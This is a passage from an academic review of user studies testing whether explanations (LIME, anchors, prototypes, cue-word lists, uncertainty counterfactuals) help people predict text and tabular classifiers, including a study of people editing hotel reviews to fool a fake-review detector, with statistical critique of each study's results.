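In the counterfactual test, participants saw a review, its true label, the classifier's output and an edited version, and predicted the output for the edited version. After up to 32 reviews, they went through the same reviews again with an explanation of the output for each original. A program made the edits by swapping a few words, usually no more than five, for words with similar meanings. It generated 10,000 versions of each review and picked one at random from those that kept or changed the label, whichever the test required.

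Hase and Bansal go slightly too far in attributing any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations alone. In both tests, participants answered the same questions twice, and in the second round of the forward test they had also seen the examples again. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for part of a gain, and tiredness could hide one.

### Four design choices

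According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier simulation test had combined four features: keeping the explained texts separate from the test texts, measuring a baseline without explanations, balancing the classifier's right and wrong outputs, and making participants answer every question. If participants could skip texts, an explanation that applied to only one review in a hundred could get a perfect score from that review alone. Of the four features, Chen and colleagues' experiment had at most the forced answers.

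The screening quiz checked that participants understood the balance of right and wrong outputs, so they knew that naming the true label would not work. But half of the outputs in the sample were wrong, compared with about a fifth in ordinary use, so the scores don't show how well people would predict the classifier's outputs day to day.

### What each explanation showed

**LIME** showed five words with signed weights. In an excerpt beginning "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys", "look" (+0.15) and "best" (+0.10) counted towards "positive", and "teenagers" (−0.08), "they" (−0.12) and "cynical" (−0.18) counted against it. Adding all five weights to a baseline of 0.54 gives 0.41, which is below 0.5, so the label was "negative".

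**Anchor** showed a rule, a word or set of words that almost guarantees the same label whenever it appears. For one positive review, the rule was the word "bittersweet".

**Prototype** explanations showed a similar case, together with up to six words that made the two texts similar. They require a special classifier that compares each new review with 40 stored examples, or prototypes, per class. The score of a class is

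score = highest value of exp(−d²) among the prototypes of that class

where d is the distance between the review and the prototype in the network's internal representation. The label is the class with the higher score, so the nearest prototype decides it.

**Decision boundary** explanations showed a series of small edits to the review that ended with the opposite label. The method generated 10,000 altered versions of the review and chose the one that changed the label with the fewest edits. It then displayed up to four steps toward that version, with the balance of evidence at each step.

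**Composite** explanations combined all four.

The words in the LIME display whose weights oppose the label are effectively uncertain words, although LIME calculates its weights differently from the methods of Chen and colleagues. The LIME condition therefore tested the kind of combined display they recommended.

### Results

Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 62.7% of the outputs correctly on film reviews and 70.7% on the income data. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with explanations, averaged over the forward and counterfactual tests. The 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

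| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (−8.6 to +10.6) | +11.3 (+2.4 to +20.1) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (−7.7 to +11.1) | +5.0 (−3.6 to +13.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (−6.0 to +13.4) | +1.7 (−8.4 to +11.8) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (−15.2 to +11.3) | +5.3 (−4.8 to +15.4) |
| Composite | +3.8 (−7.3 to +14.9) | +0.3 (−10.0 to +10.6) |

All five intervals for film reviews include zero. The only clear gain in the table is for LIME on the income data. Hase and Bansal don't explain why LIME worked better there, but it may be because every person in the income data has the same few attributes. What a reader learns about the weight of one attribute therefore applies to the next person, while the words that matter in one film review may not appear in the next.

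Hase and Bansal also combined both datasets and split the results by type of test. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests (+1.0 to +18.1) but changed it by −2.6 points in forward tests. They suggest that a similar case may help only when it is shown next to the text in question. They don't report the counterfactual gain for movie reviews alone.

These two positive results are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, and at a 5% significance level, an average of one in 20 would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The p-values were 0.014 for LIME on the income data and 0.032 for prototypes in counterfactual tests, both above the 0.0025 threshold that a strict correction for 20 comparisons would set.

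### What the wide intervals leave open

The results for film reviews don't rule out an effect of explanations. For LIME, the interval of ±9.6 points implies a standard error of about 4.9 points. The true gain would have to be about 2.8 times that, or 14 points, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding a significant effect. In Schmidt and Biessmann's experiment, highlights raised people's accuracy in judging film reviews by only 4 to 7 points. Hase and Bansal would probably have missed a gain of that size, and they themselves advise treating their results cautiously.

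In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how to test for the absence of an effect. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs, with a highlight over the part that supposedly decided the answer. In different groups, the highlight overlapped the right part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Before collecting data, they decided that a loss of 10 percentage points in accuracy, or two more mistakes in 20 questions, would matter. They then tested whether each loss was above zero and whether they could rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

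Two comparisons showed no significant difference in accuracy. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with 85% overlap than with 100%, but this result was inconclusive because the true loss could have been more than 10 points. Between 70% and 55% overlap, the difference was 1.9 points, and the data ruled out a loss of 10 points, so any real difference was small.

The same method makes the film review results easier to interpret. Suppose only a gain of 10 points or more would matter. With standard errors calculated from the published intervals, a one-sided test at the 5% level narrowly rules out a gain that large for LIME, Anchor and decision boundary explanations, but not for prototype or composite explanations. If a gain of 5 points would matter, all five results are inconclusive.

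Narrower intervals require more responses, which are expensive to collect in person. This is one reason to repeat such tests with trained models instead of people.

### A review where explanations helped and one where they didn't

Hase and Bansal describe two counterfactual questions in detail. One used the one-line review saying that the movie "sucks" but has "a funny moment or two". The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers", and the label stayed "positive". Three of six people predicted this correctly without explanations, and five of six did with LIME or prototype explanations.

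The LIME display shows how a negatively weighted word can help a reader predict the label after an edit. The baseline and the weights for "funny" and "moment" add up to 1.04, and "sucks", with a weight of −0.23, lowers the total to about 0.8. The edit keeps both positive words and replaces "sucks", the main negative word, with the milder "bothers". To bring the total down to 0.5 and change the label, "bothers" would need a weight of about −0.5, more than twice as negative as that of "sucks". A reader who saw only "funny" and "moment" would know that the edit kept the supporting words, but not how much "sucks" had lowered the total or how much more negative its replacement could be before the label changed.

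The prototype explanation worked without a negative word. It showed a similar review, "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", and marked "but" and "funny" as important. The edited review kept the same pattern of a complaint followed by faint praise.

However, the improvement is two more correct answers across two kinds of explanation, on a question that Hase and Bansal chose because it went well. The example illustrates how a negative weight can help but doesn't measure how often it does.

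The other question was about "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The classifier labeled it "positive". The edited version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the label changed to "negative". Only 7 of 13 people predicted this with explanations, and no kind of explanation improved on the score without them. Each failed in its own way:

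- Anchor's rule was that reviews with "bittersweet" are positive. The edit removed that word, so the rule no longer applied.
- LIME gave a baseline of 0.91 and five words with weights smaller than 0.04. Three of them were the words that changed. Removing all three would lower the total by less than 0.12, so a careful reader would have wrongly predicted "positive".
- The decision boundary explanation showed a different edit that produced a negative label, with "sappy" in place of "bittersweet". It was hard to tell whether "teary" would have the same effect.
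- The prototype was a review of another film, with no important words marked.

Part of the problem is that the weights describe words in the original review, but the edit added new ones, so the LIME display doesn't show how "devoid" will affect the prediction. Chen and colleagues' confidence question avoids this because it only deletes words, and the display already covers every deleted word.

Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in the reasons their participants wrote down. People predicted well when the new question depended on a criterion that the explanation had stated. When the question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, they had to guess. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing but irrelevant detail.

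Their results also depended heavily on the choice of edits. Without explanations, participants scored 82% when the edit swapped one quantifier for another, such as "all" for "some", but only 36% when it overturned an assumption behind the question. Explanations changed the scores by −2 to +6 points, depending on the type of edit.

### Later tests of the same kind

Later experiments with a similar design also found little or no gain. Arora and colleagues describe theirs as a stronger negative result because participants could edit the texts and see how the classifier's predictions changed.

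Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, followed Hase and Bansal's forward procedure with 241 students and staff at their university. The classifier had to tell whether an Amazon review was about chocolate bars or about something else, such as a gaming mouse. Participants studied 20 reviews and predicted the outputs for 10 others, before and after seeing one of three kinds of explanation:

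| Explanation | Before | After | Change | Average rank for usefulness (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent words about the product | 76.2% | 72.8% | −3.4 | 1.6 |
| Five most influential words (SHAP) | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| Sentences written by GPT-3 | 69.7% | 70.1% | +0.4 | 1.7 |

The standard deviations imply 95% intervals of about ±3 points, much narrower than Hase and Bansal's. Taken alone, the fall of 3.4 points would be statistically significant, but the group that fell the most had also started the highest, and all three groups finished close together. This pattern would be expected if the groups differed by luck in the first round and moved back towards the average in the second. The intervals also account for variation between people but not between the test reviews, of which there were only ten.

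Two of the three explanations had little chance of helping because they didn't come from the classifier. The frequent words were counted in reviews that the classifier had accepted. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was given only the review and the label and wrote a plausible justification. Only SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, measured what the classifier did. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues also don't report balancing correct and incorrect predictions, and they suspect that some participants judged the reviews for themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output.

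*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) used a sentiment classifier that added up a fixed score for each word, so the highlighted scores fully explained its output. The classifier made predictable mistakes, such as labeling "Not bad!" negative and "I don't like it!" positive. Mechanical Turk workers studied 20 example sentences with a heat map, a bar chart or no explanation, then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 more sentences, half of which it mislabeled.

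The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. For people who didn't also try out their own sentences, the estimated gain over no explanation was about 5 points for heat maps and 4 for bar charts, each with a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so small gains remain plausible.

Studies that leave out some of the four design choices report much larger gains. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that group highlighted passages by theme. People's accuracy in predicting the classifier's output rose from 81% to 98% on beer reviews and from 71% to 87% on news articles. But participants saw the explanation for the same text they had to label, and most of the classifier's outputs were correct. Accuracy also rose with all three rival methods, including those that participants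 found confusing, a pattern that leakage would also produce.

### Do people know which explanations help them?

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They then checked whether higher ratings predicted correct answers to the matching counterfactual questions. For film reviews, with 640 answers, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The result for the income data was almost the same. As with the main results, a weak relationship remains possible, but the ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped.

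The averages for each kind of explanation match this. On film reviews, LIME had the highest rating (4.8) but raised accuracy by only 1.0 point. In Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' survey, people ranked the frequent words as most useful, although accuracy fell in the group that studied them. Neither ordering is reliable, because there were so few kinds of explanation and the effects were so small, but neither is evidence that people can tell which explanation helps them most.

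Baer and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 between ratings and prediction accuracy when the highlights were fully correct. With less accurate highlights, most correlations were close to zero. At 55% overlap, people predicted barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Readers usually can't tell whether an explanation is accurate, so they can't tell whether to trust their own sense of understanding.

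Schuff and colleagues disagree with Hase and Bansal on this point. They asked people how predictable the classifier seemed. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions in a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for other factors, including trust. People who trusted the classifier more predicted it less accurately. However, the simple correlation between the ratings and accuracy was only 0.05, so the ratings alone are almost useless for judging how accurately someone predicts the classifier. Heat maps made the classifier feel more predictable than bar charts did, although both showed the same scores and neither had a significant effect on accuracy. When Schuff and colleagues made the classifier partly random, people predicted it less well but felt just as able to predict it.

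The same caution applies to preference votes, such as the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where 71% of workers preferred uncertain words. A vote is a reasonable way to choose between two displays that do equally well on a prediction test, but it can't replace the test.

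## Predicting a fake-review detector with access to the model

Arora and colleagues let people experiment with the classifier, whereas participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test could only study examples that someone else had chosen. In Arora and colleagues' study, 173 Mechanical Turk workers rewrote hotel reviews and watched a fake-review detector's confidence change as they typed. None of the explanations clearly made them better at predicting the detector's labels. But a list of words that the detector associates with each label, shown alongside highlights, helped them lower its confidence, even on later reviews where they saw neither.

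### Why fake reviews make a good test

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built the original collection of reviews in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They took 400 five-star reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid 400 Mechanical Turk workers to invent others for the same hotels. The workers had to imagine they worked in the hotel's marketing department and their boss wanted a fake review. Negative reviews, added later, doubled the collection to 1,600.

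People are bad at telling fake reviews from real ones. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time. One called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, although half were. The students also hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Arora and colleagues trained two detectors on this collection. One, a logistic regression that adds up a fixed weight for each word, was right 87.8% of the time. The other, BERT, was right 89.8% of the time.

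Matching the classifier by simply judging the text works on film reviews but not here. If someone is right about 57% of hotel reviews, the average for the three students, and their mistakes are unrelated to BERT's, they will match BERT only 56% of the time:

0.57 × 0.898 + 0.43 × 0.102 = 0.56

A score well above 56% would therefore suggest that the person had learned something about the detector. The choice of a hard task also fits a later result from Poché and colleagues, who used language models as participants and found that explanations helped these participants most when the texts were hard to classify directly.

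People can learn something from the detectors, which rely on patterns few readers would think of. In Ott and colleagues' best classifier, "chicago", "husband" and "luxury" pointed to a fake review, while "floor", "bathroom" and "small" pointed to a genuine one. Ott and colleagues suggest that liars have trouble inventing spatial details, so they write more about things outside the hotel, such as the reason for the trip.

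Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) had already tried to teach people these patterns in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, though they asked participants for each review's true label rather than the detector's prediction. Short tutorials raised accuracy only to about 60%. Adding highlights to the test reviews, with each word coloured by the label it supported, raised it to about 70%. In interviews, many participants said they had memorised words such as "chicago", and one couldn't "find a rhyme or reason" for them. Lai and colleagues suggested letting people add or remove words to see how the model's prediction changes, as Arora and colleagues later did.

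### How the test worked

Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. This order gave them less time to forget what they had learned, a problem in Hase and Bansal's study. Every review had two stages:

1. **Guessing.** The participant read the review and guessed whether the detector had labeled it genuine or fake.
2. **Editing.** The participant learned the detector's label and confidence, then had up to three minutes to rewrite the review so that this confidence fell. The label and confidence updated a few seconds after each change. The stage ended early if the label flipped.

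On training reviews, everyone outside the control groups also saw explanations while editing, with highlights that updated as the text changed. The highlights appeared only after the guess, so they couldn't reveal the label. On test reviews, these participants had the same live feedback but no explanations.

Edits had to preserve the experience described in the review. They could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about unfriendly staff. Arora and colleagues discarded submissions that changed too much of the text and checked the rest by hand. When an edit within these rules flips the label, it exposes a weakness in the detector, because the review still describes the same stay.

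Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each of them saw the detector's response to about 225 different texts. Participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test saw model responses to 16. Participants in the fake-review study earned $20 for about 90 minutes, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flipped label, which gave them a reason to try.

### What the participants saw

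Seven groups of about 25 people took part. Two worked with the logistic regression, one without explanations and one with words highlighted according to their weights. The other five worked with BERT. One saw no explanations, one saw LIME highlights, one saw highlights from integrated gradients, one saw highlights from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT, and one saw those same highlights plus a list of cue words.

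**Integrated gradients** come from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Saliency uses only the gradient at the text itself, which can miss a decisive word. If the confidence is already 99.9%, a slight change to any word makes almost no difference. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore start from a blank baseline, which for text can be a set of zeros in place of the words, and move gradually towards the real input, averaging the gradients along the way:

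S_i = (x_i − b_i) × average over t from 0 to 1 of [gradient of f for input i at the point b + t(x − b)]

Here x is the real input and b is the baseline. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the total change in the output. In the toy review, "great" scores +0.47 and "dreadful" scores −0.28. Their sum is 0.19, the same total as for the Shapley values, but divided differently between the two words. The method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations per text, far fewer runs than sampling Shapley. Like the other scoring methods, it gives negative scores, so it could supply uncertain words too.

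**The linear student** explains BERT as a whole instead of one review at a time. Arora and colleagues downloaded another 13,700 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, ran BERT on them, and trained a linear model to reproduce BERT's predictions, including its mistakes. They therefore didn't need to know which reviews were genuine.

Researchers call this kind of training distillation. Arora and colleagues took the idea from *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018), in which Liu, Wang and Matwin trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that recognised handwritten digits and predicted the outcome of Connect-4 games. These trees were about 1% to 5% more accurate than trees of the same depth trained on the original labels. A network's raw scores contain more information than a label. For example, if a network gives a picture of a dog 90% for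 "dog" and 10% for "cat", the scores also show that the dog looks a little like a cat.

A linear student model gives a word such as "floor" the same weight in every review, whereas BERT's response to it can depend on the rest of the sentence. The student's whole vocabulary can therefore be ranked by weight. During training, one group saw 40 **global cue words**, the 20 from each end of this ranking.

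The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, but this may be weak evidence that it copied BERT well. If almost all of these reviews were genuine and BERT was as accurate on them as on the original collection, BERT labeled about 90% of them "genuine", and a student that always answered "genuine" would have agreed with it just as often. Arora and colleagues don't report how many of the reviews BERT labeled "genuine". The editing results are better evidence that the student had learned something about how BERT classifies reviews.

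### Guessing the label

The table shows the average results. The guesses cover both training and test reviews, and the editing results are for test reviews only.

| Detector and explanation | Labels guessed correctly | Fall in confidence (points) | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
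| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, linear student | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, linear student and cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. The BERT control group scored 57.1%, about what people would score by judging the reviews themselves. The logistic regression was no easier to predict than BERT, even for people who saw its weights, although researchers often regard such models as inherently interpretable.

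These results do not rule out a benefit. The estimated gain from the student's highlights was 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to +8.8. The averages also include guesses from the start of the session, before participants had seen many explanations. If an explanation started helping only halfway through, the average would show half of its eventual benefit.

### Lowering the confidence

People who had trained with the cue words were clearly better at editing test reviews. Their edits lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 9.2 in the control group, and flipped 31.6% of the labels, compared with 12.4%. After adjusting for which reviews people received, the estimated differences were 14.3 points in the confidence reduction (8.7 to 19.9) and 18.7 points in the share of labels flipped (10.8 to 26.6).

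The adjustment accounted for differences between the five sets of test reviews but not between participants. If the analysis treated each person's ten test edits as independent when they had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7, and the interval for confidence would widen to roughly 4 to 25 points, which is still above zero.

The average drops in confidence don't describe a typical review. In the paper's example, the detector started with about 98% confidence, so flipping the label lowered its confidence in the original label by at least 48 points. If most reviews started that high, flipped reviews account for about two thirds of the average drop in both groups. The cue words probably helped mainly by producing more flips, and the detector's confidence may have hardly changed for many other reviews.

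The evidence that the other explanations help is weaker. The student's highlights without the list gave an estimated gain of 5.0 points on test reviews, but the interval (−0.7 to +10.7) includes zero. LIME and integrated gradients gave no clear gain.

The paper is inconsistent about the logistic regression. The text says that people who had seen the word weights lowered the confidence by 3.0 points more than the control group (p < 0.05), but the table of estimates gives 2.9 points and p < 0.1. The table's interval, −0.2 to +6.0, includes zero, which is consistent with the weaker result. The abstract presents this gain as a finding, but it is better to treat it as unproven.

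### Why editing may be easier to learn than guessing

The people who became best at manipulating BERT were no better at predicting it. Arora and colleagues had expected something like this. They argue that people may pick up a few associations they can use when editing, even if they don't understand how all the factors in a review combine.

Suppose a detector adds up word weights and labels a review "fake" if the total is above zero. A review contains "Chicago" (+0.8), "husband" (+0.6), "bathroom" (−0.7) and "floor" (−0.5), and its other hundred words add up to −1.0. The total is −0.8, so the label is "genuine" with 69% confidence. Someone who has learned only those four weights gets a total of +0.2 and wrongly guesses "fake". But because they know that "bathroom" counts towards "genuine", they can predict that removing it will lower the detector's confidence in that label, even without knowing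 the other hundred words' weights. Removing it changes the total to −0.1 and lowers the confidence to 52%.

Adding up evidence is hard even when every weight is visible. In the first experiment of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers to predict a linear model's estimates of apartment prices. People who saw the weights of a two-feature model predicted its estimates most accurately. People who saw all eight weights of a larger model did worst, behind those who saw no weights. The invented hotel reviews average 116 words, so adding up the evidence in one would involve a much longer sum.

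Editing also allows trial and error. The control group lowered BERT's confidence by 9.2 points without explanations, using only the live feedback and whatever they had learned from earlier reviews. An editing score therefore needs a control group too. It still has a statistical advantage over a guess, which is only right or wrong, because it measures how far the confidence moved.

Neither task requires a person to know why a word matters. Someone can insert "bathroom" into every review and succeed without knowing that fake reviewers avoid describing rooms. The editing results show that people learned which words change BERT's confidence, which is useful but narrower than understanding the detector.

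### Why the word list carried over to new reviews

The next table shows how much more each group lowered the confidence than its control group did, first with the explanations on screen and then without them.

| Explanation | On screen (points) | Removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, word weights | +13.8 | +2.9 |
| BERT, LIME | −0.3 | −2.9 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | +6.7 | +1.0 |
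| BERT, linear student | +11.7 | +5.0 |
| BERT, linear student and cue words | +19.1 | +14.3 |

The group with the list kept about three quarters of its advantage. People who had seen the logistic regression's weights as highlights kept only about a fifth, even though the highlights showed exactly how the detector worked. They could use the highlights but learned little they could apply to the next review.

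One likely reason is that highlights show which words matter in a single review, and the next review contains different words. To learn a general pattern, participants have to notice which words recur and which prediction each one favors, while working under a three-minute limit. The list gives them this information directly.

Highlights also mark only words already in the text, so they suggest what to remove but not what to put in its place. The same problem arose in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test. The cue words for the opposite label suggest what to add, and participants used them. On test reviews, about 18% of insertions and about 17% of deletions contained a cue word.

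The list may have had an unfair advantage, though, because participants worked on their own computers and some could have written the words down. This is plausible because Lai and colleagues' participants found a list of general rules too long to remember. Whether people memorised the list doesn't matter to a designer who can leave it on screen. The effect of the list alone is also unknown, because nobody saw it without the highlights.

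LIME's highlights didn't help even while they were on screen. Participants did pay attention to them, since 67% of first substitutions in the LIME group were on the top fifth of highlighted words, a higher share than for any other explanation. But editing those words did less to lower the model's confidence than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student. LIME computes its weights by deleting words, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when a person replaces a word.

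The student's better results are surprising because it only imitated BERT, while LIME and integrated gradients were applied to BERT directly. Similarly, Lai and colleagues found that when people judged the true label, highlights from a simple linear model helped them more than highlights from BERT, although BERT was the more accurate detector. A rough description that stays the same across texts may be easier to learn from than a more faithful one that changes with each text.

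### Editing and the deletion question

Arora and colleagues' editing task tests much the same knowledge as Chen and colleagues' confidence question about deleting words. Both require people to know which way a word moves the confidence, without having to work out the label from the whole text. This makes it more plausible that Chen and colleagues' workers found the confidence question easier than guessing labels, whichever words they saw.

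The editing task is a stricter test because participants have to find the words themselves, they can't succeed by habitually answering "yes", and a control group shows how well people do without help. It also uses words whose effect is less obvious. Most readers can see that "dreadful" counts against a positive review, but they have to learn that "Chicago" makes a hotel review look fake to the classifier. Participants didn't measurably learn such associations from LIME or integrated gradients highlights. So the high scores for uncertain words on film reviews may come more from what people already knew about the words than from the highlighting.

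The cue-word list also combines the two kinds of word that Chen and colleagues compared. When the detector labels a review "fake", any of the 20 "fake" cue words in it are likely to be important words, and any of the 20 "genuine" ones are likely to be uncertain words. A participant can lower the detector's confidence by removing "fake" cue words or adding "genuine" ones. Arora and colleagues always showed the two halves of the list together, so we can't tell from their results which half helped more. Giving each half to a separate group would compare the two kinds of word on the same task.

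## Scores, examples and sentences that explain uncertainty

A display can tell people about a model's uncertainty with highlighted words, a score, an example or a written sentence. A score such as "69% confident" shows how uncertain the model is, while an uncertain word such as "dreadful" shows why its confidence isn't higher. Learning when the model will be uncertain is harder, because people have to judge its confidence on a new input without seeing the score. The workers in Chen and colleagues' experiment didn't have to do this, because they already knew the model's confidence.

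Three studies tried other formats. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) used pairs of examples to teach people when a model would be uncertain. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) compared confidence scores with explanations as ways to help people understand a model. Sun and colleagues had language models write sentences explaining their own uncertainty. Only this last study used text, and it was the only one that didn't ask people to predict anything, so none of the three shows that its format helps people predict a text classifier.

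| Study | What people saw | Data | What people predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antorán and colleagues | A similar input that the model is certain about | Tables of personal data, images of digits | Whether the model would be certain about a new input |
| Papantonis and Belle | Confidence scores, and the influence of each attribute | Tables of personal data | The model's label for a new person |
| Sun and colleagues | Sentences about agreeing and conflicting passages | Text | Nothing (they ranked the sentences) |

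### An example that would make the model certain

Antorán and colleagues start with an input that the model is uncertain about and look for the smallest change to that input that would make the model certain. For instance, a model might be uncertain whether a loan applicant will repay, but certain about a similar applicant who is ten years older. Comparing the two applicants shows a reader what the uncertainty depends on.

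Most of their models were Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many plausible versions of a network instead of relying on one. Such a model can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because the training data contained little like it. The method gives every candidate input a cost and searches for the lowest:

cost = model's uncertainty about the candidate + distance between the candidate and the original

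Suppose the uncertainty about the original is 0.9. Changing one attribute lowers it to 0.3 at a distance of 0.2, for a total of 0.5. Changing four attributes lowers it to 0.1 but at a distance of 0.8, so the total is still 0.9. The method would choose the single change because its total is lower.

A search that changed the input freely would often produce nonsense, such as an applicant aged −10. Antorán and colleagues therefore train a second network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. The search changes the code instead of the input, which keeps the candidates close to realistic data.

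The method produces a complete new input, which can contain something the original lacks. In one example, it repaired the lower part of a badly written digit. Highlighting uncertain words can't reveal missing evidence in this way.

### Predicting when the model will be certain

Someone who knows how a model chooses its labels, and can predict every one correctly, may still not know when the model will be uncertain. In data about whether defendants would reoffend, Antorán and colleagues found that the label depended only on age and previous convictions, but the other attributes could raise or lower the model's confidence.

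Their main test used this dataset and another about students' academic performance. Each of the 18 questions showed three records: one that the model was uncertain about, one that it was certain about, and a new one. Participants had to say whether the model would be certain about the new record. They were graduate students in machine learning, ten in each of four groups. All the groups saw the same uncertain records and the same new records, but the certain record came from a different source in each:

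- a random choice from the test data
- a real record that other people had picked as similar to the uncertain one
- a single step away from the uncertain record, in the direction that reduces the model's uncertainty fastest
- the new method

| Source of the certain record | All questions | Model was certain | Model was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| People's choice | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
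| Random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Single step | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

The percentages imply that the model was certain about 10 of the new records and uncertain about 8. Someone who always answered "certain" would therefore have scored 55.6%, more than the group that saw the single-step records.

Most participants instead answered "uncertain" too often. Antorán and colleagues think this happened because a participant in a pilot stage had carefully paired each new record with a similar uncertain one. The correction for a habit of answering "yes" also works here. It subtracts the share of "certain" answers when that was wrong from the share when it was right. The difference is 67 points for the new method, about 31 each for random records and people's choices, and 13 for the single step. The new method therefore leads because participants using it were better at telling certain cases from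 uncertain ones.

The size of the lead is less certain. Antorán and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 but acknowledge that their test assumes independent answers. Each person answered 18 questions, and if one person's answers had a correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval for the lead over people's choices would be about 5 to 35 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval would just include zero.

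The pairs also stayed on screen, so participants didn't have to remember anything and could succeed by judging which of the two records the new one resembled more. That comparison gives useful knowledge of the model, but only of how it behaves on records similar to that pair.

A smaller test with handwritten digits comes closer to teaching people when a model will be uncertain in general. Antorán and colleagues removed sevens with a dash through the stem and fours with a closed top from the training data, so the model was uncertain about such digits. Five graduate students saw a set of digits, each with a note of whether the model was certain about it, and then judged whether it would be certain about new digits, with 67% accuracy. Another five saw the same digits and notes, plus the changes that would have made the model certain about the uncertain ones, and scored 88%.

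This comparison has a proper control, and the new digits came without explanations, so the explanations couldn't give the answers away. But each group had only five people and ten questions. The uncertainty also had a simple cause that anyone who noticed it could describe in a few words. Probably no single feature like the dashed seven accounts for most of a film review classifier's uncertainty.

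Applying the method to text would require a network that can turn a code into a readable review. Hase and Bansal's similar decision boundary explanations, which showed edited reviews that led to the opposite label, didn't clearly help. Choosing a real review instead of generating one would be easier, but in the test with tables, the records that people chose worked no better than random ones.

One example may not be enough either. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) points out that many different changes can make a model certain about the same input. It extends the method to produce a varied set of these changes, and adds a faster version meant to summarise them for people who audit a model.

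### Confidence scores and explanations compared

Papantonis and Belle asked 112 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether people earned more than $100,000 a year, using eight attributes such as age, education and occupation. For each person, workers gave an answer, saw advice from a model that was right about 75% of the chosen cases, and then gave a final answer. The four groups, apparently of 28 people each, saw increasing amounts of information:

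1. The model's prediction.
2. The prediction and the model's confidence in it.
3. All of this, plus how often the model was right when it gave each answer (91% for the lower salary and 59% for the higher one).
4. All of this, plus charts of how much each attribute influenced this prediction and the model's predictions in general.

After 12 practice cases and 16 main ones, workers took a test of nine multiple-choice questions about the model. Two were forward simulation questions. In one, workers had to predict the model's output for a 41-year-old married man who worked 60 hours a week in sales. In two other questions, they chose which change to a person's attributes would reverse the prediction, and in another two they judged whether a given prediction was correct.

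Scores are the number of questions answered correctly out of two. The table shows how much higher each group scored than the group that saw only predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Extra information | Predict the label | Find the change that reverses it | Judge whether the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +0.25 (−0.35 to +0.85) | −0.04 (−0.42 to +0.35) | +0.25 (−0.25 to +0.75) |
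| Confidence and accuracy | +0.14 (−0.32 to +0.60) | −0.14 (−0.46 to +0.17) | +0.04 (−0.39 to +0.46) |
| Confidence, accuracy and explanations | +0.50 (+0.07 to +0.92) | +0.89 (+0.53 to +1.25) | −0.04 (−0.50 to +0.42) |

Only the group with explanations was clearly better at predicting the model's label. Its gain was half a question, or 25 percentage points. Papantonis and Belle conclude that explanations improve understanding of a model in ways that uncertainty estimates do not.

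The evidence for this is good for reversing a prediction but weaker for predicting the label. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw everything except the explanations, which trailed by about 10 correct answers out of 56. The group that saw only predictions and confidence trailed by 7. Papantonis and Belle report no statistical test of either gap, and both could be due to chance.

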